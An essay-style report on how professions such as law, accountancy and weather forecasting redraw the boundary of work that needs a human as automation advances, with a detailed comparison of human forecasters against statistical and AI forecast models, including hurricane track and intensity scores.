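# How professions redraw the boundary of irreducibly human work as automation advances

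## What a profession claims when it says a task needs a human

Professions such as medicine, law, pharmacy and accountancy are occupations whose members apply specialised knowledge to other people's problems and usually control who may join. Machines have been taking over parts of this work for decades. When they do, the members or their representative body often publish a new account of what the work essentially is. The new account tends to give up the part the machine now does and focus on something else, such as judgement or contact with the patient. This report calls a dated public statement of this kind a *redefinition*. Weather forecasters, pharmacists, translators and mathematicians have all produced them.

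When a profession redefines which work needs a human, it is partly forecasting which work will stay with humans, and some of these forecasts are old enough to check. They have some practical interest because people who design human oversight of AI systems now make very similar claims about which jobs a person must keep. Checking a forecast first requires identifying the kind of claim it makes, because different facts would disprove "a machine cannot do this", "patients want a person" and "the law requires a signature".

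### Professions and the work they control

Sociologists have no sharp test for what makes an occupation a profession. The essay *The professions as an object of study* (2008) describes a profession as an overlap of skill, knowledge, credentials, association and prestige, so an occupation can have several of these and still not count as one. Journalism is a familiar borderline case because anyone may practise it without a licence or a degree. Most of the occupations relevant here have an *occupational body*, meaning an association, college, institute or union that acts for its members. These bodies oversee training, issue or influence licences, and lobby to reserve certain work for their members.

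A *task* is a piece of work with a describable result, such as finding every termination clause in a stack of contracts. A *role* is a position that a person holds, with a set of tasks and usually a duty to answer for them. When machines take over a task, employers and legislators decide what becomes of the role, which may lose some drudgery, gain other tasks, or disappear because the lost task was its only purpose. Public argument easily confuses the two. For example, a solicitor's responsibility for a merger file does not show that a human needs to read it.

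The sociologist Andrew Abbott gave the most influential account of how professions hold on to tasks in his 1988 book *The System of Professions*. He uses the term *jurisdiction* for the accepted link between a profession and the work it controls. Professions compete for jurisdictions within a single system, so a change in one profession's jurisdiction affects its neighbours. For instance, psychotherapists took over work from the clergy, while lawyers and accountants settled their competing claims.

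Abbott divided professional work into diagnosis, inference and treatment, a scheme that Møller, Skovsgaard and de Vreese (2025) explain in *Reinforce, readjust, reclaim* using his comparison with medicine. In diagnosis, the professional gathers information and works out what kind of problem the client has. In inference, she reasons from that problem to a suitable remedy, and in treatment she applies it. A lawyer does the same when she classes a client's grievance as a breach of contract, weighs which remedy is worth pursuing on these facts, and drafts the claim. Expertise is hardest to replace in inference. If a diagnosis always leads to the same treatment, no inference is needed, and a clerk with a rulebook, or a program, can choose the treatment.

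Møller and colleagues use this scheme to show that journalists were redefining their work before computers existed. When material from public relations agents flooded American newspapers in the 1920s, journalists set themselves apart by stressing objectivity, balance and news analysis. When they faced bloggers some eighty years later, they adopted the newcomers' methods instead. Møller and colleagues treat AI as another such competitor and think journalism is badly placed to meet it. Reporters seldom deal directly with the people they write for, so their diagnosis involves little human contact that a machine would have to imitate, and years of cost-cutting have already made much of the rest of their work routine.

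Abbott argued that some occupations can survive the loss of a task by moving to other work because they have abstract knowledge. Beauticians can obtain a licence and estate agents can write a code of ethics, but in his view only abstract knowledge lets a group redefine its problems and claim new ones. Medicine, for example, has claimed alcoholism, obesity and hyperactivity in children. A general theory of disease covers conditions that nobody had in mind when the theory took shape, so doctors can argue that a new trouble is also a disease. People whose skill is tied to one instrument or procedure cannot make that kind of argument.

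Librarians, by contrast, reduced cataloguing, once an esoteric skill, to rules and passed it down to clerical staff. *The system of professions*, a 2019 review of Abbott's book of the same name, highlights this example from his chapter on information work. The review also notes a serious limit. Abbott's theory has so many variables, with no formula for weighting them, that it can show where professions will fight over work but not who will win. It explains why a threatened profession issues a redefinition, but not whether the redefinition will hold.

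Disputes over who should do a task also move at different speeds in the workplace, in public opinion and in law, the three settings Abbott distinguished. *What Are the Issues of Focusing on Irreducible Uncertainties in Professional Work?* (Champy, 2018) sets out the timing. At work, people see daily which methods fail, and Abbott thought that effectiveness wins out there within two or three years. A profession's public image lasts more like ten or twenty years, and a boundary formalised in law is even harder to change. Abbott defined professional power as the ability to keep a jurisdiction that the system should already have taken away. So humans' exclusive charge of a task is weak evidence that they do it better, because the law may not have caught up.

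### Marking the border, and keeping it unwritten

The sociologist Thomas Gieryn introduced the term *boundary work* for the ways in which scientists set science apart from other pursuits. Scholars of the professions adopted the term, which now covers whatever a group says and does to distinguish its work from that of others. Faulconbridge, Sarwar and Spring's *How professionals adapt to artificial intelligence* distinguishes social boundaries, which decide who gets access to work, from symbolic ones, which decide who counts as an insider. In pharmacy, the social boundary lets pharmacists dispense drugs but limits assistants to managing stock and delivery under direction, while the symbolic boundary leads colleagues to discount assistants' ideas about good practice. Boundary work includes both licensing statutes and casual remarks that contract review isn't really law. A profession also does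 boundary work when it redefines its work in print to distinguish it from what a machine does.

In a 1970 study of reforms to French university hospitals, the French sociologists Jamous and Peloille saw a difficulty in deciding what a profession should put in print. They divided any occupation's work into *technicality*, the part that people can set down as explicit rules, and *indetermination* (English writers usually say indeterminacy), the part that rests on private judgement. They proposed that professions have a high ratio of indetermination to technicality.

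*Autonomy, evidence and intuition* (Traynor, Boland and Buus, 2010) describes the dilemma this ratio creates. If doctors justify themselves by pointing to the rules they follow, outsiders can learn the rules, check the doctors against them and eventually do the work themselves. If doctors appeal to indetermination instead, they escape inspection, but an untrained healer can then claim equally good intuitions, and nobody can prove the doctors' are better. Most professions try to stay somewhere between the two.

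Jamous and Peloille had predicted that low-status groups would push for explicit rules and that elites would resist in the name of judgement. The rise of evidence-based medicine, the movement to base treatment on published trials and guidelines, tested this prediction in the 1990s. Traynor (2009), in *Indeterminacy and technicality revisited*, finds that the pattern roughly held. A fairly low-status medical speciality promoted the movement first, and nursing, still establishing itself, was keener than medicine on formal procedures. Both nonetheless insisted that the guidelines missed the subtle expertise of daily practice. When Traynor and colleagues held discussion groups with 26 London nurses in 2008, the nurses moved between defending rules and defending judgement. One called intuition "quite dangerous" as a basis for a clinical decision, while others explained why they could not follow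 guidelines to the letter with a family in the room. The nurses treated experience as the final arbiter.

Jamous and Peloille's I/T "ratio" is a figure of speech, since neither half has units. Critics complained as early as 1977 that it was unclear whether the two were describing the work or the way professionals talk about it. The talk is easier to study than the work itself. This criticism is useful for interpreting how professions redefine their work. When a profession says its core is judgement, that shows how it wants people to see the work, but doesn't establish how much of the work could be written down.

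*Tacit knowledge*, a term from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, is skill that people can use but cannot fully put into words. *Codification* turns a skill into explicit rules, data or software that others can use. For most of the history of computing, programmers needed to know the rules of a job before a machine could do it, so tacit knowledge protected its holders from machines as well as from rivals.

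Machine learning weakened that protection. Faulconbridge, Elmholdt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generative machine learning in professional work and professional service firms* that the software now works out its own rules for getting from the data to the desired result, and that humans often cannot explain those rules. Lawyers label a few thousand sentences as break clauses or not, and the program learns to spot break clauses without anybody having defined one. A lawyer who cannot explain how she recognises a risky clause still leaves a record of the clauses she marked as risky, and with enough of these examples the program can learn to recognise them too. Tacit skill is probably safest now where no such record exists, or where experts cannot agree whether an answer was good.

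Champy offers a more principled defence of judgement. He argues that some work, above all medicine, involves what he calls irreducible uncertainty, where each case is singular and complex and standard solutions can do harm. Such work requires what Aristotle called practical wisdom, which means using science but also deciding what to do where science gives no answer. It also involves ranking conflicting aims, as when a doctor must weigh extra weeks of life for a dying patient against comfort and dignity. I find this description convincing, or at least hard to deny, but it doesn't show that the work needs a human. Humans and machines both face uncertainty that no rule removes, and we won't know which copes better until somebody compares them. The need to rank aims is a stronger argument, because the worry is less that a machine would choose badly than that the choice belongs to the patient,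 or to somebody who can answer for it.

### Four claims and what would refute them

That last worry is a claim about who has the right to decide, which is different from a claim about skill. When professions redefine which work needs a human, they mix at least four kinds of claim, often in the same sentence.

A *capability claim* is the claim that machines cannot do the task as well as a human. To test it, researchers can give both the same cases and compare the results against a standard agreed beforehand. The harder part is making the comparison fair. The cases have to include awkward ones in the proportion in which they occur in practice, and the human should be the practitioner a client would actually get, who is seldom the best in the field. A single trial can settle whether machines do the task as well today. No number of failed trials can confirm that machines never will, though one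 success would refute that claim.

A profession makes a *preference claim* when it says that people want a human to do the task even if a machine does it equally well. A patient who asks for a human because she expects fewer mistakes is relying on a capability claim instead, and her preference should fade as she learns that the machine's record is as good. Surveys that ask whether people would rather see a person therefore prove little. Better evidence comes from what people choose when they know the two are equally good and must bear the difference in price or waiting time. If nearly everyone takes the machine, the claim fails as a defence of the occupation, though a small market for the human version may survive. The preference must be the client's, not the professional's own wish to keep doing the work.

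An *authority claim* is the claim that law, licence or ethics reserves a task, or responsibility for it, to a human. Trials of the machine have no bearing on it. As a statement of present law, it fails if the statute contains no such rule or the legislature repeals it. As a statement of what the rule ought to be, it depends on reasons, and evidence can undermine some of those. One common reason is that a human signature protects the client. If the signers approve nearly everything that reaches them, including errors that an auditor planted as a test, that reason no longer holds, even if the rule remains law. Another is that there must be somebody to sue, but an insurer or the machine's manufacturer might serve that purpose as well. Where the law reserves only responsibility, a machine can do the whole task, leaving the human with a formal role and almost nothing to do.

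The fourth kind, the *complementarity claim*, is that human and machine together do better than the machine alone. Testing this requires results for both the pair and the machine alone. A trial that compares the pair with an unaided human shows only that the tool helps the human, which is much easier to establish. The answer can also change with each new version of the machine, because the habits that help a person catch a weak system's mistakes may also lead them to override a strong system's correct answers.

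A task can also stay with humans because automating it is not yet worth the money, which implies nothing about human abilities. Whether it is worth the money depends on wages, on how often the task comes up, and on what it costs to buy the machine and fit it into the workplace. If the price of the machine halves, the task may be automated even though the worker's skill hasn't changed. Outsiders can easily mistake this for a limit on what machines can do, because in both cases a person is still doing the job. Cost can also mean that nobody does a task. Faulconbridge and colleagues found English law firms starting to review all of a client's supplier contracts, some of them decades old, a job clients had never been willing to pay lawyers to do by hand.

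### A lift, a wedding and a pharmacy

Operators of older lifts needed skill to slow the car by hand and stop it level with the floor. Once the controls did the levelling and passengers pressed their own buttons, the claim that the job needed human skill no longer held. Suppose four buildings still kept an operator. An office block keeps one because passengers are nervous in a car with nobody at the controls, and a grand hotel because guests like to be greeted. A third building has a union contract that requires an operator on every shift, and the owner of the fourth has not yet replaced the old machinery. The job would look the same to a visitor in all four. The nervous passengers' preference came from a fear about safety, and it fades as they get used to riding alone. The contract expires and the old lift wears out. Years later only the hotel still has an attendant, in a city that once had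 thousands.

A wedding officiant is nearly the opposite case. The ceremony counts because a person with the right standing performs it, even though a loudspeaker could pronounce the words and a website could record that both parties consented. The claim is about authority rather than skill, so better machines don't weaken it. A legislature could remove the requirement by letting couples marry by filing a form. Many couples would still ask somebody to officiate, which suggests that they already preferred a human, apart from the legal rule.

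The harder case is a hypothetical machine that matches a good pharmacist in every measurable way. It catches the same share of dangerous prescriptions, its customers take their medicines just as reliably, and they report feeling just as well listened to. This rules out the capability claim, but the complementarity claim may survive. If the pharmacist and the machine each miss 5 in every 100 dangerous prescriptions and their misses are unrelated, only one in 400 gets past both (0.05 × 0.05), a twentieth of what either would miss alone. If they miss the same ones, adding the pharmacist gains nothing. The benefit therefore depends on how far their errors overlap, which could be measured. But a second machine that made different errors would bring the same gain, which is a further problem for anyone defending the need for a pharmacist.

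Some customers will want a human pharmacist anyway, and the pharmacy can find out how many. Licensing law will reserve the final check for a pharmacist until a legislature changes it. If customers turn out not to mind a machine, the law changes, and a second machine does the double-checking, someone may still feel that the machine lacks something essential to being a pharmacist. They might be right, but they would need to name something that would be different in the world if they were wrong. If they can't, no later event will count against their claim.

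### Definition by remainder

In about 1970, Larry Tesler, a computer scientist who helped build an early text editor at the research centre Xerox PARC, made the classic remark on claims of this sort. People usually quote it as "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet", but Tesler writes in his *CV* that he actually said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". The popular version is a joke about AI researchers, whose successes stop counting as AI. Tesler was talking about people who define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, and who must therefore decide that anything a machine or an animal can do is not intelligence.

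*Definition by remainder* treats a profession's human work as whatever machines cannot yet do. Under this definition, the statement "machines cannot do the human work" was true in 1970, is true now, and will still be true when only one task remains. Because it cannot be false, it predicts nothing. A profession that wants to make a prediction has to write down a dated list of tasks, so that somebody can later compare the list with what machines can do.

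The remainder, meaning the work machines cannot yet do, is a sensible basis for dividing up today's labour. A US appeals court used a similar rule in *Lola v. Skadden* (2015), when it reasoned that document review which a machine could do entirely was not the practice of law. Abbott's professions keep adding to W, their total work, and the remainder can grow for a long time if they add new work faster than machines absorb the old. But that growth would not support the original claim about which tasks were safe from automation.

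Remainder definitions most often go unnoticed in vague uses of the word "judgement". If a program does something that people used to call judgement, they can relabel it as routine and still say that judgement is human.

### What professionals chose to keep

Something close to this happened in the mid-sized accounting and law firms in England that Faulconbridge and colleagues studied between 2018 and 2020. The study drew on 85 interviews and 876 trade articles and reports. The firms, with revenues of £25 million to £250 million, were adopting tools such as Kira, which finds particular clauses in contracts, and InFlo, which checks a company's transactions for signs of trouble. Junior staff had done this work by reading contracts page by page or working down spreadsheet rows.

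Professionals first accepted that the software was faster and often more accurate at this early-stage work, and they reclassified it. "It's basically admin, it's not being a lawyer," one law firm's innovation manager said. Until recently, qualified or trainee lawyers had been doing it, and clients had been paying for it as legal work. Most of the people quoted in favour of giving up this work were partners, managers and technologists, who had not been going through the documents themselves.

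The professionals then restated which work remained human. One law partner spoke of an element of professional judgement "that no machine can ever do", which is a capability claim in its least testable form. A managing partner claimed complementarity, predicting that lawyers with AI would always beat both lawyers alone and technology alone. That is the right comparison, but no single trial could confirm the "always", and the interviews include no trial of this kind. They are good evidence of what professionals asserted, but those professionals had an interest in the answer.

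The firms also took on new kinds of work, as Abbott would have expected. One law firm analysed the pattern of a client's employment disputes and then sold the client training for its managers. Accountants, who could now examine every transaction instead of a sample, began to advise clients on how their accounts departments ran. This work needed people who understood the software, so the firms let technologists into client meetings that had been closed to them five years earlier, and in some cases made them partners. Bringing in the people who ran the machines helped the professionals maintain the boundary between their own work and the work machines could do.

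The tools in that study sorted and extracted existing material. By 2026, Faulconbridge, writing with largely different co-authors, was describing generative systems that appear able to take on professionals' interpretive and advisory functions, the same functions the interviewees had fallen back on. The line between collating and advising, which had looked natural in 2019, followed the limits of that year's software rather closely.

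Members of a profession may disagree about which work to keep for humans. *Same Threat, Different Futures*, a paper for a sociology conference in August 2026, reports 72 long interviews in which physicians described which tasks they hoped AI would take and which they hoped to keep. They differed on whether to protect specialised analysis or patient care, and on whether to do so by doing the work themselves or by overseeing AI. Some wanted to go on diagnosing with AI as an aid, while others would let AI diagnose and check the results. A third group would hand over the analysis to have more time with patients, and a fourth would supervise AI that worked on its own, so as to reach people who now get little care.

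In these interviews, women leaned towards doing the work in person and men towards oversight. Physicians trained in the United States wanted to keep the analysis, while those trained abroad put more weight on providing care. These are hopes about the future, not evidence of what machines can do. They still matter when reading an official redefinition, which gives one answer on behalf of everybody. The higher-status groups preferred oversight, so a professional body whose leaders come from those groups may well announce that oversight is the core of the job while many of its members would rather examine patients.

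## Weather forecasters on judgement in hard cases

Weather forecasters have argued for about fifty years that hard forecasts need a human, and few claims about capability have been better tested. Weather services keep both the human and computer forecasts for the same place and time, and within days each can be checked against the actual weather. The comparison covers whichever forecasters were on shift and includes hard days as often as they occur, so the usual complaints about unfair trials mostly don't apply.

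If anything, the comparison favours the humans, because a forecaster sees the computer's forecast before she issues her own and is free to copy it. When her forecasts are worse than the computer's even with this help, that counts against the complementarity claim as well as the capability claim.

### Guidance, and a warning about passing it on

The computer's forecast starts with *numerical weather prediction*. A program takes current observations of the atmosphere and solves the physical equations that govern its motion, step by step, up to tomorrow or next week. The results have systematic errors, so since the 1970s the US National Weather Service has corrected them with *model output statistics*, or MOS. Its statisticians compare past model output with the weather that followed at a particular station, and fit an equation linking the two. If the model tends to run three degrees too warm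 at some airport on clear winter nights, the equation subtracts three degrees. Forecasters call all such products *guidance*.

In *Operational forecasting using automated guidance*, a paper for the American Meteorological Society's annual meeting, Snellman (1977) warned against meteorologists merely passing on automated guidance. He had trained during the Second World War and expected colleagues to think he was living in the past, but he accepted that automation was the right path. He objected to senior staff using it in ways that he thought would end the meteorologist's significant part in the finished forecast. If that happened, he warned, forecasting would cease to be a satisfying career and the public would get a worse service than the science could support. His concern about careers reflects what forecasters want for themselves, but later forecast scores bear on his prediction about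 service.

### The two tasks Brooks expected to stay human

In the 1990s, Harold Brooks of the National Severe Storms Laboratory, a US government research centre, made the prediction much more precise. In a personal essay, *The Possible Future Role of Humans in Weather Forecasting*, he asked how much people add to the guidance, and began by measuring how much room they had to improve it. In 1993, MOS forecasts of daily high and low temperatures were within 5°F of the truth 85% of the time and within 10°F more than 98% of the time. Brooks thought that improving on an error of 5°F or less was of almost no use to anyone, except near freezing. That left roughly one high and one low a week worth correcting. A forecaster could make a big difference to perhaps 14 of the 730 temperature forecasts each year.

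Brooks expected humans to keep two kinds of work: rescuing the forecast from huge errors and forecasting rare, severe events. A huge error might be guidance that predicts a cold front six hours too late, so that unexpected ice forms during a city's rush hour. Severe events are hard to forecast because thunderstorms, for example, can depend on a temperature difference of about 1°C a few kilometres up, which was too small for the models to handle. Numerical models do best when the atmosphere is behaving simply, so forecasters get the least help on the days they most need it. They also have to recognise those days in advance, and Brooks admitted that nobody knew how skilled forecasters did this.

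Brooks saw a "significant probability" that within 20 years humans would no longer take part in forecasting, except to present the result. This might happen because they really added too little, too rarely, to justify their salaries, or because managers, perhaps looking for savings, judged them by scores that didn't measure what they added.

### How a score can mislead: forecasters A and B

To show how that could happen, Brooks imagined two forecasters who each have a small amount of perfect knowledge. Forecaster A knows which days MOS will be exactly right and leaves those forecasts alone. On every other day, A moves the forecast 1°F in the right direction. Forecaster B leaves MOS alone whenever it will be within 10°F of the actual temperature, and on the few remaining days gives exactly the right temperature.

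Brooks scored both against the 1993 forecasts using root-mean-square error, a common measure equal to the square root of the average squared error. A improved on MOS by 17.4%, and B by only 11.1%. Yet nobody planning their day would notice A's changes, while B's removed all the worst mistakes.

When MOS is 5°F off, A's nudge cuts the squared error from 25 to 16, and A can make reductions of roughly that size on most days of the year. When MOS is 12°F off, B removes the entire squared error of 144, as much as sixteen of A's nudges, but B gets such a chance only about 14 times a year. A's 17.4% improvement leaves 82.6% of the root-mean-square error, and 0.826 squared is about 0.68, so A removed about 32% of the total squared error. The same calculation for B gives 21%, all of it from fewer than 2% of the forecasts.

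An average score can credit a forecaster with value that no user receives, and it can also understate value that matters a great deal. Brooks suggested scoring forecasters first on whether they can tell which days offer a chance to improve on the guidance, and then on how they do on those days. According to *The Future of Humans in an Increasingly Automated Forecast Process* (Stuart, Market and colleagues, 2006), participants at a 2004 forum of up to 200 forecasters and managers similarly wanted more weight on high-impact events and on days far from the seasonal norm.

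Brooks and the forum were right about averages, but their argument is also convenient for a profession that is losing on them, because forecasters can always say their value lies in the cases that averages hide. For the claim to be testable, someone has to define the hard cases by a rule that doesn't depend on who did well in them. The rule could select days when the temperature was far from normal, or days when the forecaster changed the guidance by more than a set amount.

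### Human and machine scores, 2003 to 2014

Baars and Mass (2005), in *Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts*, compared official temperature and rain forecasts with MOS at 29 places across the United States from August 2003 to August 2004. They used MOS from three numerical models, as well as a simple average of the three. The average matched or beat the human forecasts at nearly all the locations, and weighting the three by past performance did better still. The humans did best, relative to MOS, on the first day of the forecast and when temperatures were far from the seasonal norm, which fits what Brooks expected.

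Different models make different mistakes, so averaging several of them is an easy way to reduce error. For the same reason, a second machine could take over the hypothetical pharmacist's double-check, and weather forecasting already had a second and third machine.

The most thorough of these comparisons came from the Weather Prediction Center, which issues national rain and temperature forecasts for the Weather Service. *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* (Novak, Bailey and colleagues, 2014) used the threat score to judge forecasts of an inch or more of rain in a day. The threat score is the share of places with heavy rain either forecast or observed where it was both forecast and observed. Over two decades, the Center's forecasters scored 20–40% higher than the two main American models on forecasts for the day ahead. They scored 5–15% higher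 than the European Centre's model, which they began to receive in the mid-2000s. At the rate the American global model was improving, it would have needed about 13 years to reach the forecasters' level.

These were raw models without any statistical correction. Novak and colleagues also scored an automated product that blended many model runs, adjusted the blend for known biases and added the effects of terrain. It was ready about an hour before the human forecast, and in 2012 the two had statistically indistinguishable scores for one inch of rain and for three inches, the threshold used to represent extreme events. On maximum temperature, the corrected average of the European model's runs was significantly better than the human forecast for five to seven days ahead. Novak and colleagues concluded that it was premature to claim human superiority until forecasters could beat the best guidance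 available. All seven worked at the Center whose forecasts they were scoring, so they are unlikely to have wanted that answer.

Novak and colleagues also checked the rescue claim with an objective rule based on how much forecasters changed MOS temperatures. Small changes, which were the most common, improved on MOS by about 5%. Changes of 8°F or more were usually in the right direction and improved on it by about 15%. This is the best evidence in these studies for Brooks's idea that people can recognise a bad forecast. However, the MOS forecasts came from a single American model, and the corrected European forecasts might already have avoided some of the errors that forecasters fixed. Novak and colleagues asked for the test to be repeated against better guidance.

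Huntemann, Rudack and Ruth (2015), in *Forty Years of NWS Forecasts*, found human forecasters slightly further behind. They compared official forecasts at 79 US stations with MOS built on the American global model and with a new MOS built on the European one, from September 2012 to September 2014, for one to seven days ahead. The European version was consistently more accurate than the official forecasts on minimum temperature, hourly temperature and dewpoint, a measure of moisture, and it was also better on the chance of rain. The two were nearly level on maximum temperature.

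Huntemann and colleagues work in the laboratory that develops MOS, so their interest favours the automated forecasts over the human ones. They note that the official forecasts were at some disadvantage in hilly country because they were read off a 5-kilometre grid. The European MOS was also not yet in operational use, so the forecasters could not have relied on it. They drew the hopeful conclusion that forecasters could improve their own work by consulting it.

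Both the forecasters and their computer guidance had improved greatly in the meantime. The official two-day forecast had become as good as the one-day forecast of ten or twenty years earlier. But the Weather Prediction Center's yearly rain scores had risen and fallen almost in step with those of the American models, with correlations of about 0.9. Most of the improvement came from the models. The forecasters added a fairly steady margin of accuracy, which a second, better-corrected model could also supply.

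By this time Brooks's 20 years were roughly up. People were still issuing the forecasts, so his fear about employment had not come true. But he was right about the direction of change in ordinary forecasts, which make up nearly all of the work.

### Hurricanes

The case for human judgement was stronger in hurricane forecasting. The storms are rare and severe, the decisions that depend on the forecasts are expensive, and the National Hurricane Center in Miami employs specialists. Every six hours during a storm, they forecast the position of the storm's centre and its strongest winds for 12 to 120 hours ahead. After the season, the Center scores its forecasts and the models' against a reconstruction of each storm's track and strength.

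The Center reports *skill* as well as error, because some seasons are easier to forecast than others. Skill is the percentage by which a forecast's error falls below that of a simple statistical baseline, which is based only on the paths such storms have usually taken and the current storm's movement so far. In 2025 the official two-day position forecast for the Atlantic was off by 53 nautical miles on average and the baseline by 191, a skill of 72%.

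Human forecasters set accuracy records for Atlantic hurricane tracks at every lead time in 2024, according to the National Hurricane Center's own *Forecast Verification Report 2024 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi and Martinez, 2025). The following year the Center used AI models in its live operations for the first time, including one from Google DeepMind. These models start from the same observations as conventional ones, but they apply relationships learned from decades of past weather data instead of solving equations. Their developers didn't need examples of expert forecasters' work because the weather record contains the right answers, so forecasters' tacit knowledge is a weak reason to think their work can't be automated.

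*Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the average track errors below, in nautical miles, for the official forecast and DeepMind's model over the same set of forecasts.

| Hours ahead | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 18.0 | 18.3 |
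| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

DeepMind's model had the smaller error at seven of eight lead times in the Atlantic and six of eight in the eastern Pacific, counting two lead times that the table omits. Its Atlantic errors were 15–18% lower between one and three days ahead, a margin that Cangialosi and colleagues describe as slight. Its Pacific errors were over 20% lower at four and five days. The five-day averages are the least reliable because they come from only 59 Atlantic and 49 Pacific forecasts, many of them for the same storm a few hours apart.

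The forecasters had not got worse. If DeepMind's model is excluded from the Atlantic comparison, the official forecast ranks first at every lead time up to four days, ahead of every other model and the automated blends that weight several models by past performance. Its errors were up to 7% smaller than those of the best blend. The American global model performed very badly that year, with an average five-day error of 362 nautical miles, and the forecasters avoided following it. They had been right to claim that they improved on the available models, but within a season DeepMind's model made that claim false for track forecasts.

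The Center has been reluctant to put it that way. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett, who was also one of Novak's co-authors in 2014, said that verification over many storms showed the official forecast was better than any individual model. This is fair for 2023–25 as a whole among the models scored in all three seasons, but DeepMind's model has scores for only one of them. The Center's own figures for 2025 track forecasts contradict his claim.

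Preliminary figures for 2026 show the same pattern. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports scores for storms up to 6 September, compiled by James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center. DeepMind's model was again more accurate than the official track forecasts in the Atlantic and the Pacific, by as much as 30% at five days. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026), written after Hurricane Isaias struck the Florida panhandle, found that the model was still ahead across all storms in each basin in mid-October. For Isaias, DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours three days ahead, while the conventional European and American models put landfall too far west and at least a day late.

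The 2026 Atlantic record is thin. Commander (2026), in *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over*, counts ten named storms there, only one of which became a hurricane, compared with twenty in the eastern Pacific. The Center's own verification normally appears the following spring.

### Where the forecasters still lead

On storm strength, by contrast, the official wind forecasts for the Atlantic in 2025 were about level with DeepMind's, and those for the eastern Pacific were better at every lead time. Humans also did better on *rapid intensification*, when a storm's strongest winds rise by at least 30 knots (35 mph) in a day. This is the most dangerous behaviour to miss and about the closest example of the rare, severe event that Brooks had in mind. *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* (Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin, 2025) scored forecasts of it with the measure that Novak and colleagues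 had used for rain, which is hits as a share of all events that were forecast or occurred. For the 2025 Atlantic storms that intensified rapidly, the official forecast scored higher than every model available at the time, including DeepMind's.

Hurricane Melissa, which devastated Jamaica in October 2025, is the strongest single case for forecasters' judgement. While Melissa was still a Category 1 hurricane, the National Hurricane Center forecast that it would reach Category 5, a forecast the Center had never before made for so weak a storm. It gave almost three days' notice of a landfall at that strength. Its forecasts of Melissa's winds beat every model at nearly every lead time. But on Melissa's track, DeepMind's model matched or slightly beat the official forecast, according to slides from NOAA, the Weather Service's parent agency.

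This supports Brooks, but the forecasters who outperformed the models also had them to consult. Cangialosi and colleagues say that better regional models and the new AI ensembles gave forecasters the confidence to issue more aggressive intensity forecasts. The result is evidence that forecasters using models can do better than models alone, at least on this task and with this generation of models. The Atlantic had 23 episodes of rapid intensification that year, enough to take the result seriously, but one season shouldn't settle the question.

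It is harder to say how long the lead will last. The European Centre's AI model forecast storm tracks very well in 2025 but had no skill whatsoever on intensity, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). About a year later, in August 2026, the model's developers added a light statistical correction, the same remedy that MOS applied to conventional models in the 1970s. In tests on the 2025 storms, the correction cut the intensity error to about a third, according to Lowry. It covers only the single-run version so far and has not yet been proven in a live season.

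### What forecasters say the job is now

As their advantage in accuracy has narrowed, leading forecasters have put more weight on their other contributions. The easiest to measure is steadiness. A model's forecast for Friday can swing back and forth every six hours as new runs come in, whereas a human forecaster moves gradually until she is sure the shift is real. Novak and colleagues had already listed steadiness among the things people add. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that, after Isaias, the Center's director, Michael Brennan, said human forecasters provide "a lot of" continuity.

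This is a claim about capability, but it concerns steadiness rather than accuracy, and the Center has tested it. In 2023–25 its four- and five-day Atlantic track forecasts changed less from one cycle to the next than those of three leading global models and two automated blends. The comparison did not include DeepMind's model, which had one season behind it. During Hurricane Lowell in September 2026, that model's forecast shifted far more than the official one early on, but still had much lower errors. Lowry says the Center knowingly gives up some accuracy for steadiness, because officials find it hard to plan an evacuation around a forecast that keeps changing. That trade is reasonable and may explain part of the gap in the table, though it is unclear how much.

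Balancing steadiness against accuracy does not obviously need a person, however. A programmer could make a model steadier by averaging each run with the ones before it, with some similar loss of accuracy. A researcher could use old forecasts to find out in an afternoon or two whether forecasters strike the balance better than such a rule.

The idea of a *human over the loop* comes from the private sector. Until 2014, forecasters at The Weather Company, a commercial provider in Atlanta, edited the guidance before publication, which added at least two hours' delay. *A Human Over the Loop Forecast Paradigm at The Weather Company (TWC)* (Rose, Eck and colleagues, 2015) calls this arrangement human in the loop and describes what replaced it. Forecasts now go straight from computer to customer, with no time allowed for a person to check them first. Forecasters instead draw shapes on a map and attach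 instructions, such as a ceiling on snowfall or a mention of scattered frost, which the software applies when a customer asks for a forecast in that area.

The company had considered full automation, but its meteorologists persuaded it that forecasters still improved the first 60 hours or so of the forecast, mainly for rain, snow and unusual weather, and would continue to for another 10 to 20 years. Unlike most claims that humans complement automation, this one estimates how long it will hold. The work it describes is much the same as Brooks's rescues. The company's forecasts did improve after the change, but Rose and colleagues credit much of that to a better underlying system, so the figures don't show how much the humans contributed.

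In a June 2015 survey, several forecasters said they found it hard to give up control. One found it difficult to believe that their edits under the old system had improved the forecast less than they had thought. Another, who used to need up to two hours to finish the forecast for a third of the country, now felt confident after about 30 minutes. The most common complaint was that they couldn't easily see what the system was currently publishing. One estimated that a forecast needing correction might be out for half an hour before anyone could fix it. Forecasters who are there to catch bad forecasts need to be able to see them. They also need to keep the skill to recognise them, which may fade when they seldom forecast for themselves.

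Participants in the 2004 forum had already compared forecasters with airline pilots, who let the aircraft fly itself and step in at critical moments. But they mainly predicted a shift from forecaster to "communicator or interpreter". They expected only modest further gains in accuracy, and thought that helping people make better decisions offered more. Stuart, Hartfield and colleagues (2022), in *The Evolving Role of Humans in Weather Prediction and Communication*, reached a similar view after a series of webinars and panel discussions. They expected forecasters to edit automated forecasts only for high-impact events, and saw the lasting human role mainly in communication and in advising emergency managers and other decision-makers. They also thought that in some decades people might mostly build the algorithms, check the results and maintain relations with users.

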